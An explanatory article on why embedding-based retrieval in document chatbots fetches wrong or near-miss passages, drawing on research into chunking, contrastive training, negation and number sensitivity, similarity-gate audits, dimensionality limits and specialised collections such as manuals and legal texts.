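# Why Embedding Search Does Not Stop Domain Chatbots from Giving Wrong Answers, and What Distance Cut-offs Can Do

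## How a document chatbot searches and answers

A document chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language from a particular collection of texts, such as a manufacturer's manuals or a company's staff handbook. It relies on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue a prompt. The training text usually doesn't include the company's internal documents, so the program searches the collection for text that resembles the question, adds what it finds to the prompt, and has the model write an answer from it. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

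Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026), in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, characterise a specialised search by its user, its task and its content. In a hypothetical example, a heat-pump maker runs a chatbot for the technicians who service its products. A technician asks for the pressure limit of model HP-250. The manuals in the collection give a limit of 3 bar for a sister model, the HP-200, but none for the HP-250. The chatbot answers that the limit for the HP-250 is 3 bar. The technician sees a fluent sentence with a number that appears in a company manual, and has little reason to doubt it.

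### Where RAG came from and why companies use it

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" for a system that draws on both a language model's parameters, the numbers set in training, and an index of text. The index was built from Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For each question, a search component fetched a handful of chunks (5 or 10 during training), and BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, wrote the answer. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the better of the system's two variants gave exactly the reference answer to 44.5% of questions. The best version of T5, a model with 11 billion parameters that answered from its parameters alone, reached 36.6%.

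A smaller experiment in the same paper probably matters more to companies. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, built an index from each year's Wikipedia, and asked the system who held each office. With the matching index, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the other year's index, those figures fell to 12% and 4%. Replacing the documents therefore updates the system without retraining, but the low figures also show how heavily its answers depend on what the index contains.

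Practitioners give similar reasons for choosing RAG. Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, interviewed 13 people who had helped build such systems at firms in fields from hotel software to medicine. Some valued being able to add company knowledge without fine-tuning (training the model further), which costs more. Several said retrieval reduced invented answers. The goal interviewees mentioned most often was to save staff time. Most of the systems answered questions within one limited field, and most were still prototypes in mid-2025.

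Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, counts RAG among the most successful professional uses of language models and notes that the system can also show the passages behind an answer, so that readers can check it. This helps only readers who check the passages. A technician who opened the cited page would find "HP-200" at the top.

### From manual to answer

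In the form of document chatbot that Weber describes as common today, the operator carries out the steps in the first three rows below in advance and repeats them for any document that changes. The remaining steps take place each time a user asks a question.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Extract and split | Manuals, as PDF files or web pages | Short passages of plain text |
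| Embed the passages | One passage at a time | One vector (a list of numbers) per passage |
| Store | The vectors and their passages | A searchable index |
| Embed the question | "What is the pressure limit of the HP-250?" | One vector of the same length |
| Fetch | The question's vector, the index, a chosen number k | The k passages with the nearest vectors |
| Build the prompt | Instructions, the k passages, the question | One long text |
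| Generate | That text | The answer |

How documents are split determines what the search can find, because the system stores and fetches text in passages, also called chunks. The splitter in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) allowed up to 512 tokens per passage (a token is a word or part of a word). It repeated 50 tokens from one passage in the next so that a sentence at the boundary might stay whole in one of them. It split at paragraph breaks where it could, then at line breaks, then at sentence ends, and between words only as a last resort.

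Many such settings are rules of thumb. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, varied them on Natural Questions and found that overlap brought no measurable benefit and increased the work of indexing. Bennani's system searched with SPLADE, which weights individual words, so the result may differ for embedding search. In the heat-pump manuals, a bad cut could put the heading "HP-200" at the end of one passage and the table of limits at the start of the next, leaving the second passage with a pressure but no model name.

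An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts used in similar ways lie close together. OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, gives a default length of 1,536 numbers for the company's smaller current model and 3,072 for the larger one, whether the text is a phrase or several pages. A vector database stores each embedding beside its passage. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it, and the search then compares only embeddings, so the words "HP-250" play no further part until the program builds the prompt.

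In the original design, Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the answering model together on pairs of questions and answers. A firm that buys both models ready-made skips that step, so its search is not tuned to the way its technicians ask questions.

Comparing the question with every stored vector gives an exact result but is too slow for large collections. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used toolkit that also offers approximate indexes, which are faster but can miss a true neighbour. Under what the paper calls an "embedding contract", the embedding model has to produce distances that fit the task, and the index has to find the nearest vectors under those distances. An index that does this perfectly can still return the HP-200 passage, since that passage may well be the nearest one.

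The program pastes the retrieved passages into a prompt, together with the question and some instructions. One example prompt in OpenAI's guide includes the instruction to write "I don't know" if the supplied article lacks the answer. Pasting in too much text can make answers worse. Bennani used Mistral-8B, a fairly small model, and saw answer quality fall beyond roughly 2,500 tokens. Five passages of 512 tokens already come to 2,560. Larger models may work well with more text.

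The language model then writes the answer. Weber stresses that in this design the model plays no part in retrieval; it works from the passages it is given and cannot search again. (In agentic RAG, the model itself decides what to search for.) Nothing confines its answer to those passages, however. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably from clues in the text or from what BART had learned in training. This is useful for general knowledge, but if the passages lack a pressure limit that appears in no public text, the model fills the gap with a guess.

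### What "nearest" means

The fetching step needs a measure of closeness between two vectors. Write q for the question's vector and p for a passage's vector. Their dot product, q·p, is the sum of the products of matching components, and the length of a vector, |q|, is the square root of q·q. The two common measures are then:

cosine similarity = q·p / (|q| × |p|)

L2 distance = |q − p| = √((q₁ − p₁)² + (q₂ − p₂)² + … + (qₙ − pₙ)²)

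Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, so higher means closer. It ignores the vectors' lengths. L2 distance, also called Euclidean distance, is the length of the straight line between the vectors' end points, so lower means closer.

For vectors of length 1, either measure determines the other. Multiplying out the square of the L2 distance gives

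|q − p|² = |q|² + |p|² − 2 q·p

If both lengths are 1, the first two terms add up to 2, and q·p is exactly the cosine similarity, because the denominator in its definition is 1. Hence:

squared L2 distance = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

For example, q = (1, 0) and p = (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Their squared L2 distance is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.8, so the distance is about 0.63. The identity does not hold in general for vectors of other lengths. If p is (8, 6) instead, the cosine similarity is still 0.8, but the distance is about 9.2.

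OpenAI's embeddings all have length 1, and operators using other models can divide each vector by its length. Cosine similarity and L2 distance then rank passages in the same order for every question, so switching between them cannot fix a bad search. For example, if the HP-200 passage comes first by cosine similarity, it also comes first by L2 distance.

Douze and colleagues define a k-nearest-neighbour search as one that sorts the stored vectors by their distance to the question and keeps the first k. It sets no limit on how far away those k can be, so a collection with at least k passages yields k passages for any question, even if the question is about holiday pay and the collection contains only heat-pump manuals. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast this with a web cache, the temporary store from which a server delivers pages, which reports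 a miss when it lacks the page. A top-k search has no such signal, so the program that builds the prompt receives the same kind of list whether or not it contains the answer. Toolkits such as Faiss also offer a search that returns only vectors within a fixed distance, and so can return nothing. This search is the basis of a distance cut-off.

Naive embedding search compares the question's vector with the passages' vectors and fetches the k nearest passages, with no other search method and no later check. Two common additions are keyword search and a reranker. Keyword search ranks passages by the terms they share with the question, usually with a formula called BM25. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) notes that this method needs no training. A reranker is a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together, then reorders the candidates.

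### Three faults behind one wrong answer

In the HP-250 example above, no search method could have found the limit, because no manual in the collection states it. But the technician would have read the same sentence in two other situations.

Suppose the company had added an HP-250 data sheet last month, so that the collection now contained the limit. The search could still miss it if the sheet's vector lay slightly further from the question than those of several HP-200 passages. With k set to 5, a sheet ranked sixth would not reach the prompt. Even if the sheet did reach the prompt, next to an HP-200 page, the model could copy the number from the wrong one.

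Each fault has a different remedy. If the limit is missing from the documents, the remedy is to add a document that gives it, or at least to have the chatbot admit it has no answer. If the data sheet ranks sixth in the search results, the remedy is better search or a larger k. If the number is copied from the wrong page, the remedy is a better reader or a check on the finished answer. The faults can also combine. When the limit is missing or the search fails to find it, the chatbot gives a false answer only if the model also uses the HP-200 figure instead.

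Someone with access to the documents and the system's logs can tell the cases apart by checking whether the fact is in the collection and, if so, whether it was in the prompt. Doing this by hand for thousands of questions is much harder. *Re:CAP* (2026), a paper on auditing what retrieval leaves out, observes that companies typically have no labels showing which passages are relevant to which question. Their operators then depend on signals from the final answer, which cannot distinguish a retrieval failure from a failure of the model that reads the passages. Even a faithfulness score, which measures how well the answer agrees with the retrieved text, misses the omission if the decisive passage was not retrieved.

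*Beyond Top-K* (2026) provides a rare count of failures by cause, over 51 questions about a document. With embedding search, the needed evidence never entered the model's context in 13 failures, another 14 were ungrounded answers, and in 11 the system declined to answer a question that the document did answer. Five of the 51 questions had no answer in the document, and the embedding system answered four of them. An agentic system missed the needed evidence in only 5 failures and answered none of the five unanswerable questions, but it gave 21 ungrounded answers. The test is far too small to yield rates for other collections, but it suggests that getting the right passage into the prompt more often will not by itself make the answers sound.

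## What embedding similarity measures and what it misses

Embedding search depends on distances that a model has learned from examples of texts that belong together. Those examples determine what a small distance means, and the model has no explicit rule that a pressure limit for one product is useless for another. The HP-200 passage matches the question about the HP-250 in subject, kind of fact and nearly all its words, but it differs in the one digit of the product name that determines the answer.

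### How contrastive training works

Embedding models for search usually learn by contrastive training. The training data are pairs of texts that belong together, typically a question and a passage that answers it. One step of training runs roughly as follows:

1. The model embeds a batch of pairs, say 32 questions and their 32 passages.
2. The training program compares each question with its own passage and with the other 31 passages in the batch, which serve as examples of wrong results.
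3. It computes a loss, a number that is high if wrong passages score close to the right one or above it.
4. It changes the model's parameters slightly so as to lower the loss. This pulls the question's vector towards its own passage and pushes it away from the others.

*Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026), a paper on the limits of using one vector per text, gives the standard loss, which goes by the name InfoNCE. For a question q, its right passage p⁺ and the wrong passages p⁻, it is

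loss = −ln [ exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, p⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the similarity score, the sum runs over the wrong passages, and the temperature τ is a small constant that magnifies differences between scores. The fraction is the right passage's share of the total. If that share is close to 1, the loss is close to 0 and training on the example barely changes the model.

Suppose τ = 0.05, the value that Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used to train search models in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. Suppose also that the right passage scores 0.80 and the 31 wrong ones all score 0.30. Each wrong passage then adds only e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, times as much as the right one, and the loss is about 0.001. Random batches will often look like this, because a question about heat pumps is grouped with passages about tax law and tennis. The model can then get a low loss by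 matching topic and vocabulary alone.

If a near miss, such as the limit for a sister product, replaces one of the wrong passages and scores 0.78, the loss rises to about 0.51, more than 300 times its previous value. Training then adjusts the model to tell the two products apart. Developers can deliberately include such near misses, called hard negatives, but a ready-made model was probably never trained to distinguish one heat-pump maker's HP-200 from its HP-250.

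Even with good examples, the training loss depends only on similarity scores, and no step checks whether the passage meets each condition in the question. The search also uses a single vector for the whole passage. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* points out that two texts can score high because they are related overall, while a decisive detail in a small part of one has no effect on the score.

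### Negation, numbers and swapped roles

A sentence and its negation share a topic and almost every word, so comparing them helps test what embedding distances measure. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used a tool to negate the first sentence of each pair. In one pair, the first sentence was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and the second was a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine embedding models placed that first sentence closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. One model scored the negation at 0.94 and the paraphrase at 0.82.

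The polar bear example was a fairly bad case. When people had rated the partner sentence nearly equivalent to the original (0.8 to 1), it was closer to the original than the negation was in 77% of cases, averaged across the models. When they had rated it 0.6 to 0.8, meaning roughly equivalent with some important difference, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. Cao concludes that the models treat a negated sentence as a rough equivalent of the original. The human rating scale mostly measures topic, so a model needs little sensitivity to negation to do well on it.

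The vectors evidently contain some information about negation that plain cosine similarity leaves unused. Cao gave more weight to the vector components that best separated paraphrases from negations, without retraining any model. With 200 training examples, this raised average accuracy from 59% to 74% on a harder test that mixes negations with antonyms and offers three candidate paraphrases. The choice of model also matters a lot. Without any adjustment, one large model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, reached 82%, while another of similar size reached 59%.

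Numbers raise a similar problem. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared the similarity of embedded numbers with their closeness in value and in spelling, measured by how many characters or tokens must change to turn one number into the other. In 19 of 24 models, similarity followed spelling more closely. A technician would consider 30 closer to 29 than to 3, but by spelling it is closer to 3, which takes one change to reach instead of two. The test covered numbers rather than product codes, but HP-250 and HP-200 also differ by a single character.

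In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of edits. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element of the graph and generates a new sentence from it. They compared each original with a true paraphrase and with an altered sentence that stayed close to the original wording. Two people checked 200 of the altered sentences and agreed that the meaning had changed in almost all of them. The table gives the share of cases, across 29 embedding models, in which the altered sentence scored at least as close to the original as the paraphrase did. The examples are invented variations on "The large pump feeds the boiler".

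| Edit | Example | Altered sentence at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The small pump feeds the boiler | 31.0% |
| Negation | The large pump does not feed the boiler | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles | The boiler feeds the large pump | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | The pump feeds the boiler | 10.3% |
| More general word | The large machine feeds the boiler | 8.7% |

The models got most cases right, even for negation, but their performance depended heavily on how the paraphrase was worded. A true paraphrase in new words can get a lower similarity score than a false statement that reuses the original's words. Li and colleagues used two sets of paraphrases, one that kept most of the original's words and one that ChatGPT had reworded more freely. The best model's combined score fell from 0.95 on the first set to 0.80 on the second, and many other models fell much further.

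This test swaps the roles of the pump and the boiler within one sentence. Li and colleagues did not separately test replacing one product name with another. That edit is probably one of the harder cases when the two names look alike.

### An audit of similarity gates

Many programs compare two texts by cosine similarity and approve or reject the pair at a fixed cut-off, for example to remove duplicate documents or reuse a stored answer. In the August 2026 audit *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias calls these programs gates and asks whether the score reflects changes in meaning or only changes in wording.

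The audit's main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of texts that agree in meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that do not, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two agreeing pairs score 0.95 and 0.80 and two disagreeing pairs score 0.90 and 0.70, the agreeing pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means the agreeing pair always scores higher, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the agreeing pair always scores lower.

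AUROC describes the score without any cut-off. At a given cut-off, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of agreeing pairs that the gate approves and the share of disagreeing pairs that it rejects. A gate that approves everything has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, because it approves all of the agreeing pairs and rejects none of the disagreeing ones.

In ordinary writing, reversing an instruction tends to change few words, sometimes only one, while restating it faithfully can change nearly all of them. In Frias's texts, the words shared with the original made up about 72% of all the distinct words in the two texts for a natural reversal, and about 6% for a full restatement. The audit therefore used a 2 × 2 design that varies meaning and wording separately. The examples here are again invented, with "Do not open the valve under pressure" as the original.

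| | Many words in common | Few words in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | Do not open the valve while under pressure | Keep it shut until the gauge reads zero |
| Opposite instruction | Do open the valve under pressure | Release it before the gauge reads zero |

Frias tested nine configurations of seven embedding models on two tasks. One task was to judge whether two hypotheses were distinct, and the other was to judge whether a constraint had survived rewriting. Each task had ten originals, each with a variant for every cell, which made 80 pairs across both tasks.

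Embedding similarity measured shared wording very well in every configuration, but it measured agreement in only some. Across all four cells, AUROC was between 0.975 and 1 for wording and between 0.440 and 0.815 for meaning. A test of only the natural cases, close-worded opposites against freely worded agreements, would have made embeddings look worse than chance at detecting agreement. On those cases, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and never above 0.04.

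Some embeddings can represent a reversal. When reversals and paraphrases shared the same proportion of words with the original, the two strongest models distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. But word overlap varies in real texts, and the best cut-off for close-worded pairs differed from the best one for freely worded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity. A gate has only one cut-off for both, so it still can't reliably separate reversals from paraphrases.

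At five cut-offs found in existing software or vendors' advice, from 0.30 to 0.95, the median balanced accuracy was 0.525, barely better than approving everything. The best of the 90 combinations reached 0.700.

Frias also tested a gate from a working system that was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning. It caught none of the 56 edits that did so. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants who report chest tightness. The two instructions had a similarity score of 0.9608, and the gate raised an alarm only below 0.60.

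None of the 56 edits triggered an alarm, partly because the cut-off was too low for edits that all scored at least 0.83. But a better cut-off would have helped very little, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the harmful edits. Even a cut-off tuned on the test data itself reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.573 on one set of texts and 0.550 on the other.

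Changes of quantity or unit and weakened obligations were harder to detect here than negation. Negation had an AUROC of about 0.44 on both sets, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Changes of quantity or unit scored 0.160 and 0.067. Weakening "must" to "should" scored 0 and 0.125, so the weakened instructions were nearly always rated closer to the original than the faithful rewrites were. *Sentence Smith* ranked negation and antonyms as the hardest cases, but this doesn't contradict the result because it included neither of the other two kinds of edit. The result is a problem for technical manuals, since much of their content is quantities and obligations.

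The obvious fixes did not work reliably. Frias tested a rule that used word overlap as well as similarity, fixing its settings on the texts of the 2 × 2 design before running it on the two sets of texts from the gate test. The rule scored 0.750 on the first set and 0.533 on the second, which came from a separate writing session. Switching to one of the two strongest embedding models also left the gate performing at chance.

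The audit is small, with ten pairs per task in each cell of the design and one annotator labeling them. The texts are short software and clinical instructions generated by a language model, and Frias audited only one working system from end to end. The exact figures could easily differ elsewhere, but the bias toward shared wording appeared in every configuration.

Cosine search did better in a much larger test. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, had a language model reword thousands of sentence pairs from US federal regulations, keeping the meaning in half the cases and changing it significantly in the other half. Plain cosine search against the original regulations separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.919, probably because many of the changes were drastic and introduced new vocabulary. In one, a distribution intermediary could "conjure and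 impose a fee at will". Even so, at settings that left half of the cases undecided, the cosine method caught only 75% of the changed meanings among the cases it decided. Kersting and colleagues attribute its misses to the difficulty of detecting a negation inside a longer text.

### From pairs of statements to questions and passages

All of these tests compare statements with statements, but a document chatbot compares a question with passages. Weak sensitivity to negation is sometimes useful there. The question "May I open the valve under pressure?" should retrieve the passage "Do not open the valve under pressure". If the embedding model placed the two far apart, the search would miss the answer.

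This weakness does harm when the condition is part of what the user is looking for. Someone who asks which models do not need a relief valve will probably get passages about models that do. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found this kind of error in systems that search audio recordings by text description, where a request to leave out a sound often returned recordings that contained it. Changing "with" to "with no" moved the text embedding only 30% as far as changing the content did.

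Embedding similarity also causes problems when passages differ only in a condition. Suppose the manual gives one pressure limit for systems with antifreeze and another for systems without. A question about either kind of system will be close to both passages. If k, the number of passages retrieved, is small, or if many other passages are also close to the question, only one of the two may reach the prompt, and the similarity score is little help in selecting the right one.

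### Would longer vectors help?

A longer vector might have room for more of these distinctions. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) works out how many dimensions (numbers per vector) a search needs to be able to return every possible set of k passages.

Let all vectors have length 1, and let there be n passages with vectors p₁ to pₙ in d dimensions. A set S of k passages is retrievable with margin γ if some question vector q_S scores every passage in S at least 2γ higher than every passage outside it. The theorem states that if this holds for all sets of k passages, then

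C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages out of n. In the current version of the paper, the proof takes only a few lines:

1. Take two different sets, S and T. Some passage i is in S but not in T, and some passage j is in T but not in S.
2. By the definition of the margin, q_S·(pᵢ − pⱼ) ≥ 2γ and q_T·(pⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ 2γ. Adding the two gives (q_S − q_T)·(pᵢ − pⱼ) ≥ 4γ.
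3. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so |pᵢ − pⱼ| ≤ 2. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and it follows that |q_S − q_T| ≥ 2γ.
4. The question vectors for different sets are thus at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them do not overlap, and all of these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin.
5. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. The small balls together can't have more volume than the large one, so C(n, k) × γᵈ ≤ (1 + γ)ᵈ. Dividing by γᵈ gives the theorem.

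For a collection of 10,000 passages and k = 10, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ possible sets of 10 passages, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 77. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the denominator is ln 11, or about 2.4. The quotient is 32.1, so the embeddings need at least 33 dimensions. OpenAI's smaller embedding model has 1,536, so the bound does not by itself explain why a chatbot with a small collection fetches the wrong passage.

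The number of dimensions needed can be much higher than the theorem's lower bound. Weller and colleagues tested this without using any text, by letting an optimiser place the question and passage vectors wherever they worked best. For about 100 passages and k = 2, this took 18 or 19 dimensions, while the theorem requires only 4. A curve fitted to such results suggests that 10,000 passages with k = 2 would need around 130 dimensions, which is still well within the size of ordinary embeddings. That estimate is a long extrapolation, however, because the experiments used at most 45 dimensions.

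The bound is also less informative for large k than Weller and colleagues suggest. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that the best possible margin over all sets of k passages is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions there are. For k = 100 that is 0.05. Weller and colleagues' figure of 233 dimensions for 100 passages out of 10,000 assumes a margin of 0.1, which no number of dimensions could provide. Bangachev and colleagues also showed that the dimensions needed for the best margin grow only in proportion to k × log(n/k), so a collection can grow enormously before the number of dimensions becomes a problem.

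### The LIMIT test and its replies

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, on which real embedding models do very badly. Each document is a short list of things an invented person likes, and the questions have the form "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Each of the 1,000 questions has exactly two right documents, drawn from a group of 46, and together the questions cover nearly every possible pair. The small version of the test contains only those 46 documents, and the full version adds almost 50,000 about other people. Recall is the share of right documents that appear in the first 2 results for the small version, or the first 100 for the full version.

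| Method | Full version, first 100 | Small version, first 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding (4,096 dimensions) | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embedding (3,072 dimensions) | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Promptriever (4,096 dimensions) | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per text) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 keyword search | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Keyword search easily outscores the embedding models because the question repeats a phrase from the document. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. BM25 then scored lower than most of the embedding models.

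Dimension can't be the main reason for the low scores. The optimiser could fit the small version into 12 dimensions, and the models in the table have thousands. Longer vectors scored better, but the gains soon flattened out. Gemini's recall on the small version rose from 6.3% with 32 dimensions to 31.8% with 1,024, and then only to 33.7% with 3,072. Training on similar questions hardly helped either, raising one model's recall among the first ten results of the full version from near zero to at most 2.8%.

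Wikum and colleagues replied in October 2026 with a more direct test on LIMIT and 19 other datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known correct documents for each question to compute the question vector that would retrieve them best. These vectors reached at least 95% recall on nearly all the datasets. The vectors that embedding models produced for the same questions rarely reached 50% and were often below 25%. The document vectors were therefore mostly placed well enough for the search to succeed, but the models placed the question vectors poorly.

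This comparison makes the geometry look slightly better than it is in practice, because the ideal question vector is chosen with the answer already known. No model is guaranteed to find that vector from the question alone. Even after further training on BRIGHT, a set of questions that need reasoning, the stronger of two models reached a recall of only 25% on new questions, compared with 98% on the questions used in training. Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task that a small network could solve perfectly but that a broad class of training methods can't learn in any reasonable time. They acknowledge that the task is contrived and that better training than theirs may exist.

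A single vector is too small for some searches. Weller and colleagues suggested that keeping several vectors per text might avoid the limit but, as *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes, gave no formal proof of an advantage. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, then described a family of questions and documents for which single vectors need exponential size to rank correctly, while sets of vectors need only polynomial size. On ANDOR, their benchmark for such cases, single-vector models did poorly, and further training improved them only marginally but improved multi-vector models substantially.

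A technician's question about one pressure limit looks nothing like those constructions, but a page of specifications does resemble the LIMIT documents in that one vector has to represent many small facts. Longer embeddings may help somewhat, but the results on LIMIT give a firm little reason to expect that they will reliably distinguish the HP-250 from the HP-200.

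## Why specialised document collections are hard to search by embedding

A heat-pump maker's manuals cover the same few subjects repeatedly, so a question about one product resembles passages about all the others. Whether the search succeeds then depends on small differences in wording, which embedding models handle poorly. This is less of a problem with Wikipedia, which covers so many subjects that a typical question resembles only a few of its passages.

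### Terms the embedding model rarely saw

A product code such as HP-250, or a workshop nickname for a part, may not appear in an embedding model's training data. The model still produces a vector, but the vector is based only on fragments of the term and the rest of the sentence. Suppose technicians call an antifreeze additive "blue mix", while the manual uses its trade name. The vector for a question about blue mix might be close to those for passages on mixing valves.

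Familiar words can also have different connotations in a specialised field. Tang and Yang (2025), in *FinMTEB*, give the example of "liability", a neutral legal term in general use that has negative connotations in finance. They tested 15 embedding models on English finance texts, and one task compared the models' similarity scores for pairs of texts with human ratings. Simple word counts agreed with the ratings better than any embedding model did, with a rank correlation of 0.485 against 0.438 for the best embedding model. They attribute this to specialist terms and to the standard phrases that fill annual reports, but they did not test either explanation separately, and the task used only two datasets.

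The order reversed when the task was to find the text that answers a question. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, raw word counts, which are cruder than BM25, reached 0.21, while the best embedding model, voyage-3-large, reached 0.75. Tang and Yang trained an existing model on synthetic finance questions and documents, which raised its search score from 0.67 to 0.71. The general-purpose voyage-3-large still scored higher, so choosing a different model can matter as much as specialised training.

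General benchmarks give only a rough idea of which model to choose. *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* (2024) compared models' scores on the finance benchmark and on MTEB, a widely used general benchmark. The model bge-en-icl beat OpenAI's smaller model by 9.4 points on MTEB (71.67 to 62.26), but by only 1.7 points on the finance benchmark (63.09 to 61.36).

Tang and Yang go further and conclude that general scores correlate only weakly with finance scores, but their statistical analysis of seven models doesn't quite show this. The choice of benchmark generally explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model, which would also be true if the finance datasets were harder but ranked the models in the same order. None of these tests covers product codes, so a heat-pump maker would probably learn more by testing models on a hundred of its technicians' own questions.

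### Near-identical manuals

The manuals for the HP-200 and the HP-250 probably come from one template, with the same warnings, headings and maintenance steps. If so, most passages in one have a near copy in the other, and many don't contain the product's name.

Legal databases have the same problem. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) describes document-level retrieval mismatch, in which standard legal phrases lead the search to a passage from the wrong document. The paper found this to be a dominant failure in large collections of similarly structured documents. Adding a short summary of the document before each passage drastically reduced these mismatches, which suggests that the passages alone often lacked the information to tell documents apart. Broad summaries worked better than ones that experts had focused on key legal details.

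Yearly editions of a document add more copies of the same passages. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar, 2026) studied the document collections of seven US state transportation departments. California's includes the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of one set of construction specifications, each with more than 4,500 passages. The three copies of an unchanged rule can take up three of the ten search results, and a search for a rule that changed may return the wrong year's version.

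Reranking the retrieved passages does not always fix this. Subedi and colleagues used a reranker to reorder the 30 nearest passages from the Wyoming collection and keep ten. The share of answers fully supported by the retrieved text fell by 6.5 percentage points, but it rose on the other five collections tested. They attribute the drop to the reranker promoting passages on the right topic but from the wrong year or version.

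### Passages cut off from their headings

A manual may name the product only on the title page and the year only in one footer, so after splitting, most passages contain neither. Better headings would help only if they stayed attached to the passages and described them accurately. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (Loghmani, 2026) gives the example of a passage headed "Policy 104-B, Section 4: Deadlines" that contains crucial rules on who may get specialist care out of state. A person who reads the whole policy can work out what the section applies to, but the embedding model receives only the passage, which would seem to be about deadlines even with its heading attached.

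Much of this difficulty doesn't show up in public benchmarks because their texts are short. According to Verberne and colleagues, the passages in MS MARCO, the most common test collection for search, have a median length of 50 words. Patents in one specialised collection average 5,774 words. Unlike most benchmark passages, a piece of a patent or a manual often makes sense only with text from many pages earlier.

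### Answers spread over several passages

Some questions can't be answered from a single passage. For example, the pressure limit for a heat pump might be in a table, and the exception for older units in a footnote. The table will probably match the question well, but the footnote may match it poorly because it mentions neither pressure nor the product. If the search returns only the table, the model gets a limit that doesn't apply to older units.

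*StrucChunk* (2026), a paper on searching legal documents, notes that legal questions range from looking up one section to following cross-references through several. A single embedding search does not follow a cross-reference such as "subject to section 12", so section 12 reaches the prompt only if it also resembles the question.

Questions that compare versions of a document are also hard to answer with embedding search. Subedi and colleagues asked what had changed in the rules on aggregate gradation (the mix of stone sizes) between 2010 and 2021, which required finding the same section in both editions. Their system succeeded by calling a tool built for comparing versions, which the ordinary one-step search did not have.

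### Overlapping topics and semantic entanglement

Loghmani also offers a more general account of why documents written for people are hard to search. A healthcare policy may put eligibility rules, prices and legal notices side by side. Passages cut from such a document can have vectors that lie close together even though they deal with different topics. Loghmani calls this semantic entanglement and measures it within a document as follows:

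entanglement index = (pairs on different topics with similarity above α) / (all pairs on different topics)

Each pair consists of two text segments, and α is a similarity cut-off. If a document has 100 pairs whose segments are on different topics, and 71 of those pairs have a similarity above α, the index is 0.71. The index depends on the embedding model, how the text is split and who assigns the topics, so it is useful only for comparisons in which all three stay the same.

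Loghmani argues that a high index limits the share of search results that can be on the right topic:

expected precision ≤ 1 − c × entanglement index

Here c is some positive constant. Loghmani offers the inequality as a qualitative constraint, not a proved theorem. Because c is unknown and could be tiny, it rules out very little. Two segments on different topics can also lie close together without causing errors if no user's question falls near them.

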